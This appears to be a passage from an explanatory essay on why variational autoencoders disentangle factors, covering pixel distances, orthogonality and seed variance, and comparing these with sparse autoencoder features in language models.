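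The methods in the last two rows, SlowVAE and permutation contrastive learning (PCL), use extra information: they learn from sequences in which the factors change over time. SlowVAE is a variational autoencoder with a theoretical guarantee that it can identify the factors, but its score fell with the others, so in practice it still depended on the local structure of the images. PCL isn't a variational method, and its scores barely changed.

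The white square shows how a faint pattern can have such a large effect. Suppose the pattern changes only when the square moves along the upward diagonal, adding k²(dz1 + dz2)² to the metric dz1² + dz2². With k = 1, the diagonal entries become 2 and the off-diagonal entry 1, so horizontal and vertical movements change the image in directions 60 degrees apart. Movements along the two diagonals remain perpendicular. Because k depends on how quickly the pattern changes as the square moves, as well as on its strength, a faint pattern can have a large k if it changes quickly. The flicker in the Nash–Kuiper example worked the same way. A decoder would need to reproduce the pattern for it to affect training, however.

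The geometric view predicts this failure, because the altered images no longer meet its assumption. But this means that two datasets with the same factors, and images that look almost the same to a person, can give different results. However, Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns to cause this failure, and their results leave open whether real photographs have the convenient structure of the benchmarks.

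### Distances under the reconstruction loss

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) attributes the successes to pixel distances. When the posteriors of two images overlap, the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong one. This mistake adds least to the reconstruction loss when the two images are similar, so training places similar images close together in the latent space. The reconstruction loss, usually the squared pixel difference, determines which images count as similar.

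When one factor at a time was varied in the benchmark datasets, pixel distances usually agreed with differences in the factor. Images with similar sizes, for example, were also close in pixels. In Cars3D, however, pixel distance put some images in the wrong order, which may explain the poorer results on that dataset. The distances inside a trained β-VAE matched the pixel distances at every level examined.

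Their counterexample is a chess piece that can stand only in the middle of a square. Because its positions never overlap, images of any two positions differ by the same number of pixels, and pixel differences don't show which squares are adjacent. They built a dataset on this principle with factors that a person would find obvious, and leading variational methods failed to separate them. When they changed the reconstruction loss so that distances reflected the factors again, the methods succeeded. This supports the earlier conclusion that someone has to choose how to measure distance before looking for the factors.

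### What each explanation leaves out

Pixel distances can explain why a model arranges positions or sizes in the right order, but not why each factor gets its own coordinate, because a rotated code has the same distances, as Michlo and colleagues acknowledge. They also can't explain the posterior experiments, where the scores fell even though the images and the reconstruction loss stayed the same.

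The pressure towards orthogonality explains the posterior experiments, but it can't explain why the perpendicular directions on Shapes3D are the ones that people name. The Zietlow experiment shows that this match depends on the images. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and Locatello and colleagues had already said that success requires both a bias in the method and a dataset that suits it.

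Neither the images nor the form of the posterior fully explains why results vary with the random seed, since both are the same in every run. The idealised setting of Rolínek and colleagues' theorem also has no poor local minima in which a run could get stuck. Zietlow and colleagues think that several coordinate systems compete as solutions, and that this is why they could find both an entangled and a disentangled model to start from. Rolínek and colleagues found that, among repeated runs of one β-VAE on dSprites, those with more nearly orthogonal decoders had higher disentanglement scores. Orthogonality therefore helps to tell good runs from bad ones, but it doesn't explain why only some runs reach it.

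A user could measure a decoder's orthogonality without labels, though the unlabelled scores in the 2019 study did not measure it. Orthogonality might help in choosing among models on the original benchmarks, but on the altered images it would probably favour entangled models.

### Features in language models

Researchers who study language models face the same problem without any list of true factors to check against. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the vector h of activations at some point inside a language model and approximates it as

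h ≈ b + Σ_k a_k d_k,

where b is a fixed vector, the d_k are learned directions and only a few of the weights a_k are nonzero for any one input. People call the directions features and try to name them by looking at the text that activates them. There are usually far more directions than dimensions in h, so they can't all be perpendicular. Sparsity takes the place of orthogonality as the inductive bias.

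Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared between seeds. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the weights were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of the largest weights. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations, not a complete list of what the model really uses. This view is close to the third position, although the features that recur across seeds are better candidates for something real in the model.

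Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the features are basic units. They found that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones miss. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions d_k of the first, and it often split one feature into several, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The size of the autoencoder therefore affects what counts as a single feature, much as block size does in the definitions of disentanglement that allow blocks.

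Some concepts, such as dates, vary continuously and so don't fit a list of on-or-off features. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose that a model represents such a concept as a curved manifold. Under their assumptions, the cosine similarity between nearby representations reflects distances within the concept, and the shortest paths along the manifold recover the concept's geometry. They report that text embeddings and activations from language models support the theory.

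If this holds, a learner could recover a one-dimensional concept, such as the year, by measuring lengths along the curve, though its direction and scale would remain undetermined. A concept with several dimensions would still have the rotation problem. For example, distances between colours would not determine whether the axes should be hue and brightness or the amounts of red, green and blue.
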